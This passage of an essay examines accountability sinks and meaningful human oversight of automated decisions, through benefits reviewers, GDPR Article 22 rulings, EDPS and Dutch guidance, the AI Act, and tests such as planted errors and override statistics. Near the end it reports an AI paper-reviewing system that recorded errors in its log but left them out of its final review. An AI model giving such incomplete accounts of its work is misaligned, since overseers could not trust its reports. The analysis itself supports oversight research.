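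*Accountability Sinks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an extreme example. In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Schiphol Airport on a KLM flight from Beijing without import papers. Staff could not forward them to the customer in Athens, and nobody could correct the error and send them back. Staff therefore put all of them into an industrial shredder, though presumably none of those present thought this was a good idea.

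Davies set out to condemn accountability sinks, then changed his mind about some of them. We want a judge to follow the written law rather than her own preferences, so she can't be blamed for the law. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, he writes that some managers create sinks on purpose to protect themselves, while other sinks are a by-product of making decisions on a large scale. Unlike a responsibility gap, a sink can therefore be useful or deliberate. If the helpline staff can't pass on the claimant's complaint about family loans, she has met a harmful sink. The agency could repair it by giving staff a way to pass on such complaints, without deciding who was at fault.

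An agency may tell a claimant that the system made the decision and nobody can discuss it, then discipline the reviewer when a newspaper asks about it.

### Is it fair to blame someone without control?

Most people feel that it is unfair to blame the reviewer. The reasoning behind this feeling runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she had control over it.
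2. She had control only if she could recognise that the decision was wrong and could change it.
3. The reviewer could not do both.
4. So it is not fair to blame her for the outcome.

The first premise needs an exception for people who lost control through their own fault, such as the drunk driver. It also applies only to blame, not to every kind of liability. A manufacturer may have to compensate the victim of a faulty product even if nobody at the company was careless, and this seems fair because the company profits from the product and can spread the cost. The premise is therefore a reason not to blame the reviewer, but it doesn't show that the agency owes the claimant nothing.

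Three Mile Island supports the second premise, since the operators could change the outcome and we still hesitate to blame them. But knowledge and power come in degrees, and the crew of Flight 447 had some of each. Blame should come in degrees too, which is a problem for courts and newspapers that want a yes-or-no answer.

The third premise is a factual claim that is true for some files and false for others. A reviewer with 320 cases a day and time to check 40 will miss most of the mistakes. No one can fairly blame her for missing a particular one, unless something on the screen should have made her pick that file. She can be blamed, though, for checking no files at all, and she had control over any mistake that was obvious within ninety seconds.

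With these repairs the argument succeeds for many of the reviewer's mistakes, but its conclusion is only about outcomes. She also signed the file.

### Knowingly accepting an empty role

Arendt would not have accepted rule by nobody as an excuse for officials. The Harvard Crimson reported a 1964 lecture in which she condemned the theory that a functionary is only a cog, calling it moral evasion. In a related essay, which the Hannah Arendt Center's *Ethical Questions* (2019) quotes, she wanted to ask such people why they "become a cog or continue to be a cog".

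Her question was for people who had believed the system they served was evil, and she had Germans under Hitler in mind. A benefits reviewer probably believes most of the claimants on her screen are guilty, and she may be right. But a milder version of the question still applies to her. Each time she signs, she assures the claimant and the auditor that someone looked at the case. If she knows that nobody did, the assurance is false, and she controls whether to give it. She can be answerable for giving it without being answerable for the stopped payment.

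One defense of a person who goes along with decisions she can't change is that she can't afford to refuse. *Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) describes content moderators in the Philippines who handle thousands of cases a day for a few dollars an hour. A moderator who resigned on principle would lose her income, and the platform would hire someone else. It would be harsh to blame her much for staying. This defense is less convincing for a company doctor who signs insurance denials in batches and could presumably find other work.

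Another reply is that she never accepted an empty role. When she took the job, she had 25 cases a day and read them all. The agency then raised the number to 30, to 40, and eventually to 320, so her work turned into rubber-stamping gradually, with no single day on which it changed. This excuses her for taking the job and for some time afterwards, but not indefinitely, because anyone with 320 cases a day can work out that there isn't time to read them all.

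Short of resigning, she could tell her supervisor in writing that she can properly check only 40 cases a day, or mark the others as unread. If she does and the agency tells her to sign anyway, most of the responsibility for the false assurance moves to the agency. Arendt's question is harder for the managers to answer than for the reviewer, because they set the target, could do the same division, and had more freedom to choose differently.

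### Tying liability to influence

Wagner offers a way to tell how much liability a role should carry. He uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is automated in all but name because its human is only a rubber stamp. His criteria for recognising one are these:

| Criterion | The human is closer to a rubber stamp if she |
|---|---|
| Time | has little time for each task |
| Qualifications | lacks the training that the task requires |
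| Liability | carries heavy liability when the system fails |
| Support | gets little help with demanding or disturbing work |
| Adaptation | has to fit herself to the system |
| Information | can't see everything relevant to the decision |
| Authority | can't change the decision, or very rarely does |

Some roles clearly fail the time criterion. Wagner cites research in which drivers of automated cars needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A driver who has two seconds to prevent a crash doesn't have time to regain control, so the role serves only to make the driver liable.

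He proposes that liability should increase with agency, so that people with little agency carry little of it. He also objects to "binary liability", the assumption that either the human or the machine must be at fault. Under that assumption, a company can escape the rules for automated decisions by adding a person, even one who does very little. Ben Green similarly argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems.

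Two of the criteria need careful interpretation. Heavy liability does not by itself show that a role is empty, since a surgeon has both heavy liability and control. It becomes suspicious when the other criteria suggest that the reviewer merely approves what the system decides. A reviewer may also rarely disagree with the system because it is rarely wrong. Wagner gives no thresholds or weights, so a court could not simply add up the results. Still, an investigator can establish the facts about time, training and information without guessing what the reviewer was thinking.

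European aviation law already does something similar for individuals. A 2014 regulation on reporting safety incidents calls for a "just culture", in which organisations don't punish front-line staff for actions that match their training and experience, but don't tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. People report mistakes when they don't expect to be punished. In the benefits office, this rule would protect the reviewer who missed a hidden error among 320 files, but not a colleague who stopped payments to people she disliked.

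### Making deployers and designers answer

If liability should follow influence, much of it belongs to the deployer, which sets the caseload and the targets. In the benefits office, one reviewer can check 40 of the 320 daily cases, and about 11 honest claimants lose their payments each day. Checking every case would take seven more reviewers. If each costs £200 a day, the agency would spend £1,400 to prevent about 11.2 mistakes, or £125 each. If it had to pay each wronged claimant more than that, hiring the reviewers would save it money.

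But if the agency compensates only those who complain, and 2% do, the compensation would have to exceed £6,250 to have the same effect. Liability that depends on complaints will therefore change little. A regulator could instead have someone recheck a random sample of stopped payments, estimate the total number of mistakes and charge the agency for all of them.

Courts and tribunals can already make deployers pay when the harm is simple enough. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that he benefited from conditions that rarely occur together, including an identifiable victim, a single cause and a competent tribunal.

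Designers control some things that deployers can't, such as what evidence the vendor's software shows reviewers and whether its override button works. Medsker and Virmani want developers to give agents no more permissions than a task needs, and to be honest about what their products can't do. Elish suggests that certification should cover how people and machines work together. The makers of an autopilot would then have to show that ordinary pilots can take over from it when they are startled and out of practice.

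The history of car safety suggests that this can work. According to Awad and colleagues, American manufacturers had little liability for injuries to a car's occupants before the 1960s, because people blamed drivers for crashes. Regulation then required manufacturers to design cars that protect people in a crash. Drivers were still responsible for driving badly, but manufacturers had to assume that some would. Designers of a fraud-detection system could likewise assume that its reviewers will be tired.

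Some employers would respond to such liability by removing the human. Wagner accepts that these workers might matter less once they no longer shield the company, though he hopes employers would prefer to give them more time and training. If a worker had no power to change decisions, claimants lose little when the role is removed.

Moving the sanction to the agency also doesn't make it explain its decisions or correct them. An agency can treat compensation as a running cost and pay it for years without explaining anything or changing the rule, much as Australia's government kept losing Robodebt appeals. In the Salon interview, Davies says the broken feedback link needs rebuilding more than accountability itself does, and Wagner wants redress to change the procedure that caused the harm. The agency could name an official who must obtain the grounds for any disputed decision and has the authority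 to reverse it and suspend the rule behind it. It would also have to stop managers from charging every payout to the reviewer who signed the file, or she would again bear the penalty for a decision she didn't control.

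## What courts and regulators count as real human involvement

Wagner's warning that a company can escape the rules for automated decisions by adding a person applies particularly to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as losing a benefit clearly does. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed.

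Article 22 restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it no longer applies once a person takes a real part in the decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, people subject to Article 22 decisions are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and they may also lose that right when a person takes part. An agency with no legal basis for letting its software stop payments would therefore be tempted to have a reviewer click an approve button and change nothing else. Courts and regulators have had to decide how much that reviewer must do.

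### More than a token gesture

In joint guidelines in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities set out a test for human involvement. The Spanish authority, AEPD, repeats this test on its page *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision" who considers all the relevant data. Routinely applying computer-generated profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count. When an organisation assesses the risks of its system, it must also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

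The benefits reviewer has formal authority and may well have the competence, but she can't consider all the relevant data in ninety seconds if the bank statements take twelve minutes to read. On a natural reading of the test, the 40 cases she checks properly each day are human decisions and the other 280 are automated, even though she signed all of them, so her job description isn't enough to determine whether the agency complies.

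The guidelines are only the regulators' interpretation of the law, so it matters what courts have done with similar facts.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed it and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. The agency argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

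If that argument was right, the applicant had nobody to ask, because SCHUFA had not decided anything and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court feared that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies circumvent Article 22.

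Verfassungsblog notes that this result depended on a factual finding by the German court that referred the case, which was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The ruling sets no threshold for how often a bank must follow a score before the bank "draws strongly" on it.

The law can reasonably give a high rate of agreement more weight than a researcher would, even though such agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer has stopped thinking. If a court wrongly treats a careful bank's decisions as automated, the bank has to justify them under one of the exceptions and explain them, whereas applicants lose their protection if a careless bank's decisions are wrongly treated as human. But a bank might try to escape the ruling by having its staff approve a few low scorers whether or not there is a good reason.

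### Uber's risk team and Ola's scores

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases in which Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. Uber said that employees in a specialist risk team had investigated and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and the court concluded that their involvement was not much more than a symbolic act.

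In a related case, the court ordered Ola, another taxi platform, to explain how it automatically used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". A driver with a poor fraud score is in much the same position as the loan applicant in Germany, because the score may largely determine what happens next.

The Uber ruling is the more useful one for a benefits claimant. She can't see how long a reviewer spent on her file or what training the reviewer had, but the agency can. If the agency has to produce that evidence and can't, the court may disregard the reviewer's involvement. Uber's employees may have investigated carefully but kept a poor record of it, in which case the company lost for lack of evidence.

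### Questions from the Dutch regulator

Since these rulings, regulators have described in more detail what an organisation should be able to show. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance in July 2025 after a public consultation. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises its four parts on the human reviewer, the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance. Reviewers should consider relevant facts beyond those the algorithm used. They also need a clear interface, a manageable workload and real authority to override the algorithm's output.

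*Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation draft, gives an example of a practical obstacle to intervention. Monitoring software alerts a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee, and he has the authority to correct it, but he can't because nobody has ever told him how to change anything in the system.

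The draft also covers details that an agency might not think of as part of a decision. A risk score shown in red suggests guilt before the reviewer has read anything. If the software lists people alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face investigation than someone from Zoetermeer. The draft suggests adding randomly chosen people to the queue, so that reviewers can't assume the algorithm had a reason for selecting everyone they see. This would also help the benefits reviewer, who otherwise never sees an ordinary claim.

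The draft says that no single amount of time is right for every decision, but that less time makes human intervention less meaningful. Its questions include whether reviewers must complete a minimum number of cases each day and whether they suffer for going against the algorithm. It also covers Poland's employment clerks, who changed few of the computer's profiles. One adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

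According to the draft, an Austrian administrative court ruled that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. Most of the Dutch guidance is less binding. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the press release for the final version, the authority calls it practical help for organisations. The guidance leaves open when an output counts as a "decision" and when it affects someone significantly.

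### A hundred selection tools at the tax office

The authority soon applied the guidance to the Dutch tax administration, which had been at the centre of the childcare benefits affair. *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, August 2025), an explanation attached to a letter, reports that the administration was using more than 100 tools, the oldest from 1994 or 1995, to select tax returns and taxpayers for attention.

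The administration said that people intervened for more than three-quarters of these tools and that nobody did for almost 15%. For a few, it didn't know. The authority did not accept the first figure as proof that the intervention was meaningful, and told the administration to check. For intervention to be meaningful, an employee must be able to use all the relevant information, including individual circumstances. The employee must also be competent to decide, understand at least roughly how the tool reached its result, and be able and willing to go against that result. The authority added in its letter that time pressure or an unclear system can make a decision count as "solely automated" even though an employee took part.

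Human involvement isn't necessary at every step. The authority thinks an ordinary check of a tax return doesn't normally affect the taxpayer significantly, even if it takes some of her time. That could change if the administration recorded her as a risk and used that record to select her again in later years, or shared it with other agencies.

In its response, the Belastingdienst (the Dutch tax administration) said the authority was concerned that human intervention was sometimes missing, or that the administration could not yet show it was meaningful. Because this finding is about missing evidence, it doesn't establish how many of the employees merely approved what a tool had selected. It does show that a large public body could run these tools for decades without knowing this.

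### A checklist that an agency could pass too easily

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) takes a similar approach in a 2025 report, which proposes that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating automatically. The EDPS says the report isn't a legal interpretation, but under this presumption an agency would have to plan for the possibility that its reviewers add nothing, rather than find out through a court case or scandal.

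In May 2026 the EDPS followed this with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which sets out controls that institutions can use to assess themselves. Many of these controls concern the four abilities that a reviewer or claimant may lose.

| Ability | The draft by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks whether | The checklist by the EDPS looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | reviewers know more than the algorithm and could decide without it | plain-language summaries of the system's reasoning |
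| Refusal | reviewers have daily minimums or suffer for overriding | a maximum workload per shift, and authority to halt the whole system without reprisal |
| Revision | feedback from reviewers and affected people changes the algorithm | accessible appeals, with feedback leading to system updates |
| Accountability | the organisation takes responsibility for wrong decisions | decision logs, and a search for underlying causes after a failure |

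The authority to halt the whole system is particularly valuable because without it, a reviewer who finds the same mistake in ten files can only reject each result, while the software repeats the mistake in her colleagues' files. The checklist also calls for at least two people to oversee high-stakes decisions independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements. It includes ways to test reviewers, such as planting anomalies and having them decide without the system.

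Most items on the EDPS checklist don't specify numbers, so an agency could tick the boxes with a maximum workload of 320 cases a day or a training course that lasts an hour. The EDPS says the checklist isn't a formal compliance tool, which is sensible because a dishonest manager could pass it, though an honest one could learn a lot from it.

The checklist item on recording and analysing every override would show institutions whether anyone ever disagrees and why, but it could also do harm. Polish clerks knew that the system recorded their changes, and this made them afraid to make any. If an agency examines only overrides, its staff learn that agreeing is safe. The agency should examine a sample of approvals just as closely, which the checklist's separate item on sampling different kinds of outcome would allow.

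In the document's most demanding sentence, the EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, an institution should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks.

### A duty to design for oversight

Under the GDPR, an organisation can choose between involving a person meaningfully in a decision and following the rules for automated decisions. The EU's AI Act removes that choice for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that help public authorities grant or withdraw essential benefits. Article 14 requires a provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

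The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. She must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

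Article 14 mainly covers what the system lets people do. A vendor could give the benefits reviewer an excellent screen and a working override button, and the agency could still assign her 320 cases a day. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. A court could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but an agency can't yet be sure how much.

Article 14 was due to apply to benefits, hiring, credit and similar uses from August 2026. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 22 has applied throughout, and it covers software with fixed rules as well as AI.

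### Britain and Arizona

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

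The Act also lets organisations automate many more significant decisions. Strict limits remain on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health. For most other significant decisions, the organisation must tell the person about the automated decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

This gives a British company less reason to pretend that a human reviews its decisions, since it can often admit that software makes them. But a human may then step in only after the harm is done, and only if the affected person asks, so mistakes that nobody contests would go uncorrected.

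Arizona took the opposite approach for health insurance. HB 2175 requires individual review before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, and it forbids the medical director to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Because the rule covers every source, including nurses and outside contractors, an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't AI.

Like the European rules, the Arizona law doesn't say how long a review must take. Signing a batch of unopened files would clearly break the law, but a regulator couldn't easily judge a two-minute review without knowing what was in the file. So enforcement will depend on whether the regulator can see records of what doctors opened and how long they spent on it.

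### Green's case against relying on reviewers

All these rules assume that a person with enough authority, training and time can oversee an automated system effectively. Green (2022) questions that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted only decisions that were "solely" automated. Others emphasised an official's discretion or required more substantial involvement. A Washington State law, for example, allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

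His first criticism is that the policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, while most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask. More recent experiments by the European Commission's research centre, described by the EDPS, support him on discrimination. The 1,400 hiring and lending professionals who took part were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from an unfair one, and tended to put their company's interests first. Better screens and longer reviews may not help much if the reviewer wants what the biased system recommends.

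Green also criticizes these policies for making bad systems acceptable. A government might hesitate to let a faulty algorithm decide alone, but feel safe using it once someone has to approve its output. The vendor and the agency can then blame that person for any harm it causes.

He proposes "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is suitable. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they could do the task and that the algorithm improved their decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. An algorithm that violated fundamental rights would be unacceptable even with human review.

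The regulators have moved closer to his position. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends testing an algorithm together with its reviewers before using it, and warns that questions about human intervention can distract from whether the decision itself is ethical. But neither it nor the EDPS would require an agency to wait for public approval.

That part of the proposal could give the public an empty role too. Residents who receive a long technical report and a few weeks to comment may understand it no better than the reviewer understands a risk score, and officials may ignore their comments. Green's requirement for evidence seems more useful than the vote, because an independent expert could check the evidence and a court could enforce the requirement.

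### Is an imperfect reviewer better than none?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green asks too much, because a safeguard can be worth keeping even if it doesn't prevent every harm. If the benefits reviewer properly checks 40 random cases a day, she saves an average of about 1.6 honest claimants a day from losing their money. The child-abuse screeners in Allegheny County also show that officials can resist a faulty score when they have good information of their own.

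This reply is strong if the agency would use the same software with or without a reviewer. But suppose that without one, it could get permission only for a more cautious system, which flags 100 claims a day and wrongly stops payments to two honest claimants. With a reviewer, it gets permission for the larger system, which makes 12.8 mistakes a day. She corrects 1.6 of them, leaving 11.2. Claimants are worse off overall, even though she helps some of them, because her presence got the larger system approved.

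The two sides disagree partly about what to compare. The agency could fairly easily test whether the reviewer improves the existing system, because it already stores the software's recommendation and her final decision. Investigators could establish the truth in 1,000 randomly chosen cases without seeing either conclusion, and the agency could then check whether the software or the reviewer was right more often and which did more harm. At 12 minutes per case, this would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. Longer investigations would cost more, but still little compared with running the system for years.

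It is harder to find out whether reviewers make agencies adopt worse systems, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without them. Green is right about an agency if its procurement records show that officials knew the error rate and accepted it because "a human makes the final decision". Researchers could also compare places that require only a reviewer with places that require evidence that the review works, to see whether the second group rejects or repairs more systems before using them.

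## How to tell whether a human role still works

To find out whether the benefits reviewer makes any difference, an investigator can ask whether the outcome of a case would have changed if she had judged it differently. This is more useful than reading her job description, checking her training record or counting the files she has signed, since the investigator could do all three and still not know.

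A reviewer's role works only if her decision can change the outcome and depends on the facts of the case. For example, she might approve a recommendation to take away a claimant's money for fraud. To test the first condition, an investigator can ask whether the claimant would have kept the money if the reviewer had rejected the recommendation. To test the second, the investigator can ask whether the reviewer would have rejected it if a fraudulent claimant had been honest.

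Asking whether a reviewer could have changed the outcome of a single case can mislead. Suppose three reviewers vote on each case and all vote to stop a payment. The panel plainly made the decision, even though no single member could have changed it by voting differently. So the investigator should ask about many cases, including some that split the panel.

### Measuring influence in bits

Artificial life researchers have a way to measure how much effect a click has. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a general measure of how much control an animal or robot has over its surroundings. They treated its actions as messages sent through the world to its own senses, and used information theory to calculate how much information could get through. A later introduction, also titled *Empowerment* (2013), describes the result as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly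 influence the world".

The calculation starts from mutual information, written I(A; S). This is the average number of bits that someone learns about the action A by seeing the later state S. It depends on how often the agent chooses each action, so empowerment is the highest value over all the ways of choosing:

C = max I(A; S)

This maximum is the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes. It is zero when the agent has no control.

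Suppose the reviewer's approve button always stops the payment and her reject button always lets it continue. Anyone who later sees whether the money arrived can tell which button she pressed. If she presses each button half the time, the outcome gives one bit of information about her choice, the most possible with two buttons.

Now suppose the software reruns every case the reviewer rejects and still stops the payment 95% of the time. If the money arrives, she must have pressed reject, but a rejection leads to payment only 5% of the time. If the money doesn't arrive, she could have pressed either button. The capacity is now log₂(1 + 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹), or about 0.027 bits. By this measure, she has lost more than 97% of her influence, even though she still has both buttons on her screen.

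Empowerment can also cover a sequence of actions. If the reviewer could reject the same case repeatedly and each new run were independent, 14 rejections would give the claimant a slightly better than even chance of keeping her money. But if each rejection required a ten-minute form, 14 would take over two hours. Klyubin and colleagues assume the agent can freely carry out any sequence of actions, so they leave out the time and effort the actions take.

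They also count only the effects that the agent can perceive. In one of their examples, a neurosurgeon can see that a person can make a particular neuron fire, but the person never perceives it and so doesn't know she has that control. By this standard, a reviewer who never learns what happened to a claimant has no empowerment over the claimant's payment, even if every rejection takes effect. The channel from her click to the payment, as calculated above, is a better measure of whether she protects claimants. But the strict definition does identify a real problem, because she can't learn from results she never sees.

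Capacity also doesn't measure whether an influence matters to anyone. A reviewer who can choose among eight typefaces for the agency's letters has three bits of influence, while one who decides whether a claimant gets her money has only one bit.

The measure also leaves out understanding. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin still has one full bit of capacity if her buttons work. A reviewer whose button labels are swapped has the same capacity, even though she stops the payments she means to continue. A very low capacity is therefore good evidence that a role is empty, but a high capacity doesn't show that the role works. When there are only two buttons, an agency could report the share of rejections that take effect instead of calculating capacity.

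### Why an override rate proves little

An agency can't tell whether the reviewer's decisions depend on the truth just from how often she overrides the software. In an invented example, two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong, and each team overrides 30.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations it overrides | 28 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Correct recommendations it overrides | 2 of 960 | 29 of 960 |
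| Wrong decisions after its review | 14 | 68 |

A team that chose its 30 overrides at random would catch 1.2 mistakes on average, so team B does about as well as chance. The software alone would have made 40 mistakes. If every override takes effect, team A reduces this number to 14, while team B increases it to 68. The EDPS (2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Team B does not meet that standard, and the agency would make fewer mistakes without it.

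Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on the use of AI in software security, suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. Both teams would look healthy by this test, since they override 3% of recommendations and 4% are wrong. The comparison is more useful when the override rate is zero. Ghanem writes that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This is right if there are enough cases. A reviewer who checks 40 random cases a day at a 4% error rate will have no mistakes to find about one day in five. Over a month of 800 cases, she should come across about 32 mistakes, and a complete lack of objections would be hard to explain.

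She might reply that the software has improved. The agency can test this by having someone investigate a random sample of recommendations. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard statistical rule for such cases. If n checks in a row find no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If 300 sampled recommendations contain no mistakes, the agency can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong.

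### Separating good judgement from willingness to object

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people detect what they are looking for. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. A reviewer scores a hit when she overrides a wrong recommendation and raises a false alarm when she overrides a correct one.

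In this theory, each file makes her more or less suspicious that the software is wrong, and she objects if her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Wrong recommendations make her more suspicious on average than correct ones, but some correct recommendations make her more suspicious than some wrong ones. The distance between the two averages is her sensitivity, which measures how well she can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

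Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Team A's hit rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is about 0.2%, so its sensitivity is 0.52 + 2.87, or about 3.4. Team B's rates are 2.5% and 3.0%, so its sensitivity is about −0.1, which is effectively zero. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, and because team A's result depends on only two false alarms.

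Suppose managers begin to discipline team A for overriding the software. The team still recognises mistakes as well as before, but now objects only when it is almost certain. If its sensitivity stays at 3.4 and its hit rate falls to 40%, it will override 16 of the 40 wrong recommendations and hardly any correct ones. The agency might then send the team for training, but this would do little good because its members already recognise the mistakes and are afraid to object.

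An agency can get part of this information in six hours by investigating 30 overrides at 12 minutes each, which would show that team A was right 28 times and team B once. But a team that overrode only two cases, both correctly, would have a perfect record on this test even if it had missed 38 mistakes. To find those, someone must also check a sample of the approvals.

These counts don't reveal unfairness such as selection by postcode, which Gaube and colleagues would have other people monitor across many decisions.

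### From noticing a mistake to correcting it

A reviewer can notice a mistake and still fail to get it corrected. Suppose reviewers notice 70% of the software's mistakes, object to half of those they notice, and have 40% of their objections upheld. They then correct 14% of the mistakes (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4).

These figures are only an illustration, but they show why an agency should measure each stage before it spends money on a remedy. If training enabled the reviewers to notice every mistake, they would correct 20% of mistakes. If they objected to every mistake they noticed, they would correct 28%, and if every objection stood, they would correct 35%. Training is the least useful remedy here, but an agency that tested only how well people notice mistakes would probably choose it. Each rate must be a share of the cases that passed the previous stage, because multiplying rates from different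 groups of cases could give a badly wrong answer.

People and AI systems sometimes complete one stage but fail at the next. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants found evidence of a defect without recognising it, and a few recognised a defect but didn't fix it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a similar problem in an AI system that reviews scientific papers. Its developers tested the system on 115 papers, each containing one planted error. In some of its failures, the system had written the error down in its log but left it out of the final review.

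A failed correction can do more harm than a missed error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the main US food assistance programme, in which AI flags possible errors and a person tries to correct them. In a version that also included ordinary review, failed corrections were a bigger problem than errors the AI didn't flag. Ordinary review could still find an error in an unflagged case, but flagged cases received no further review, so any error the person failed to correct remained.

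### Planting known mistakes

What an agency should test depends on what it wants the reviewer to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so that person and system together outperform either alone. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may not work, while experiments with real overseers in each setting take a lot of time and money. Several indicators from ordinary work cost less than a full experiment and are harder to satisfy than a checklist.

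The most informative test is probably the seeded error, a known mistake planted in a system's output to see whether reviewers catch it. The benefits agency could take a closed case in which an investigation had cleared the claimant, attach a recommendation to stop the payment, and put the file in the reviewer's queue. If she approved it, someone would intercept the decision before it affected anyone. Because the agency knows the right answer, it can count the errors she misses as well as the ones she catches. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked this way.

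The result depends heavily on which mistakes the agency plants. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that most systems caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. People may miss different errors than AI reviewers do, but omissions are plausibly hard for people too, because nothing on the page looks wrong. For example, a benefits file that lacks the sister's letter may look complete.

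A reviewer could catch every planted mistake by rejecting every case. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so his scores don't rule this out. Ghanem would include matching cases without mistakes, so that an agency could measure how well reviewers distinguish flawed cases from sound ones, as well as how many mistakes they catch.

Planted mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, had five AI models review computer code. Each model's F1 score combined the share of its warnings that were right with the share of bugs it found, and a perfect reviewer would score 1. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones.

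That gap probably overstates the difference between planted and real bugs. The real code changes were much longer than those with planted bugs (a median of 117 lines against 5), and Kumar and colleagues counted every passage that a bug fix had removed or changed as the location of a bug. On another collection of real changes, where people had listed the problems, the same model scored 0.364. That is still less than half its score on planted bugs, so an agency should not assume that a reviewer who catches 70% of the mistakes it plants also catches 70% of real ones.

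Lijo, who repeats this warning, ran an experiment that shows one way it can happen. An AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, some of which contained a planted wrong figure. When the wrong figure came from another company in the brief, the same number appeared twice, which gave the reviewer a clue. It caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44–67% of the other kinds.

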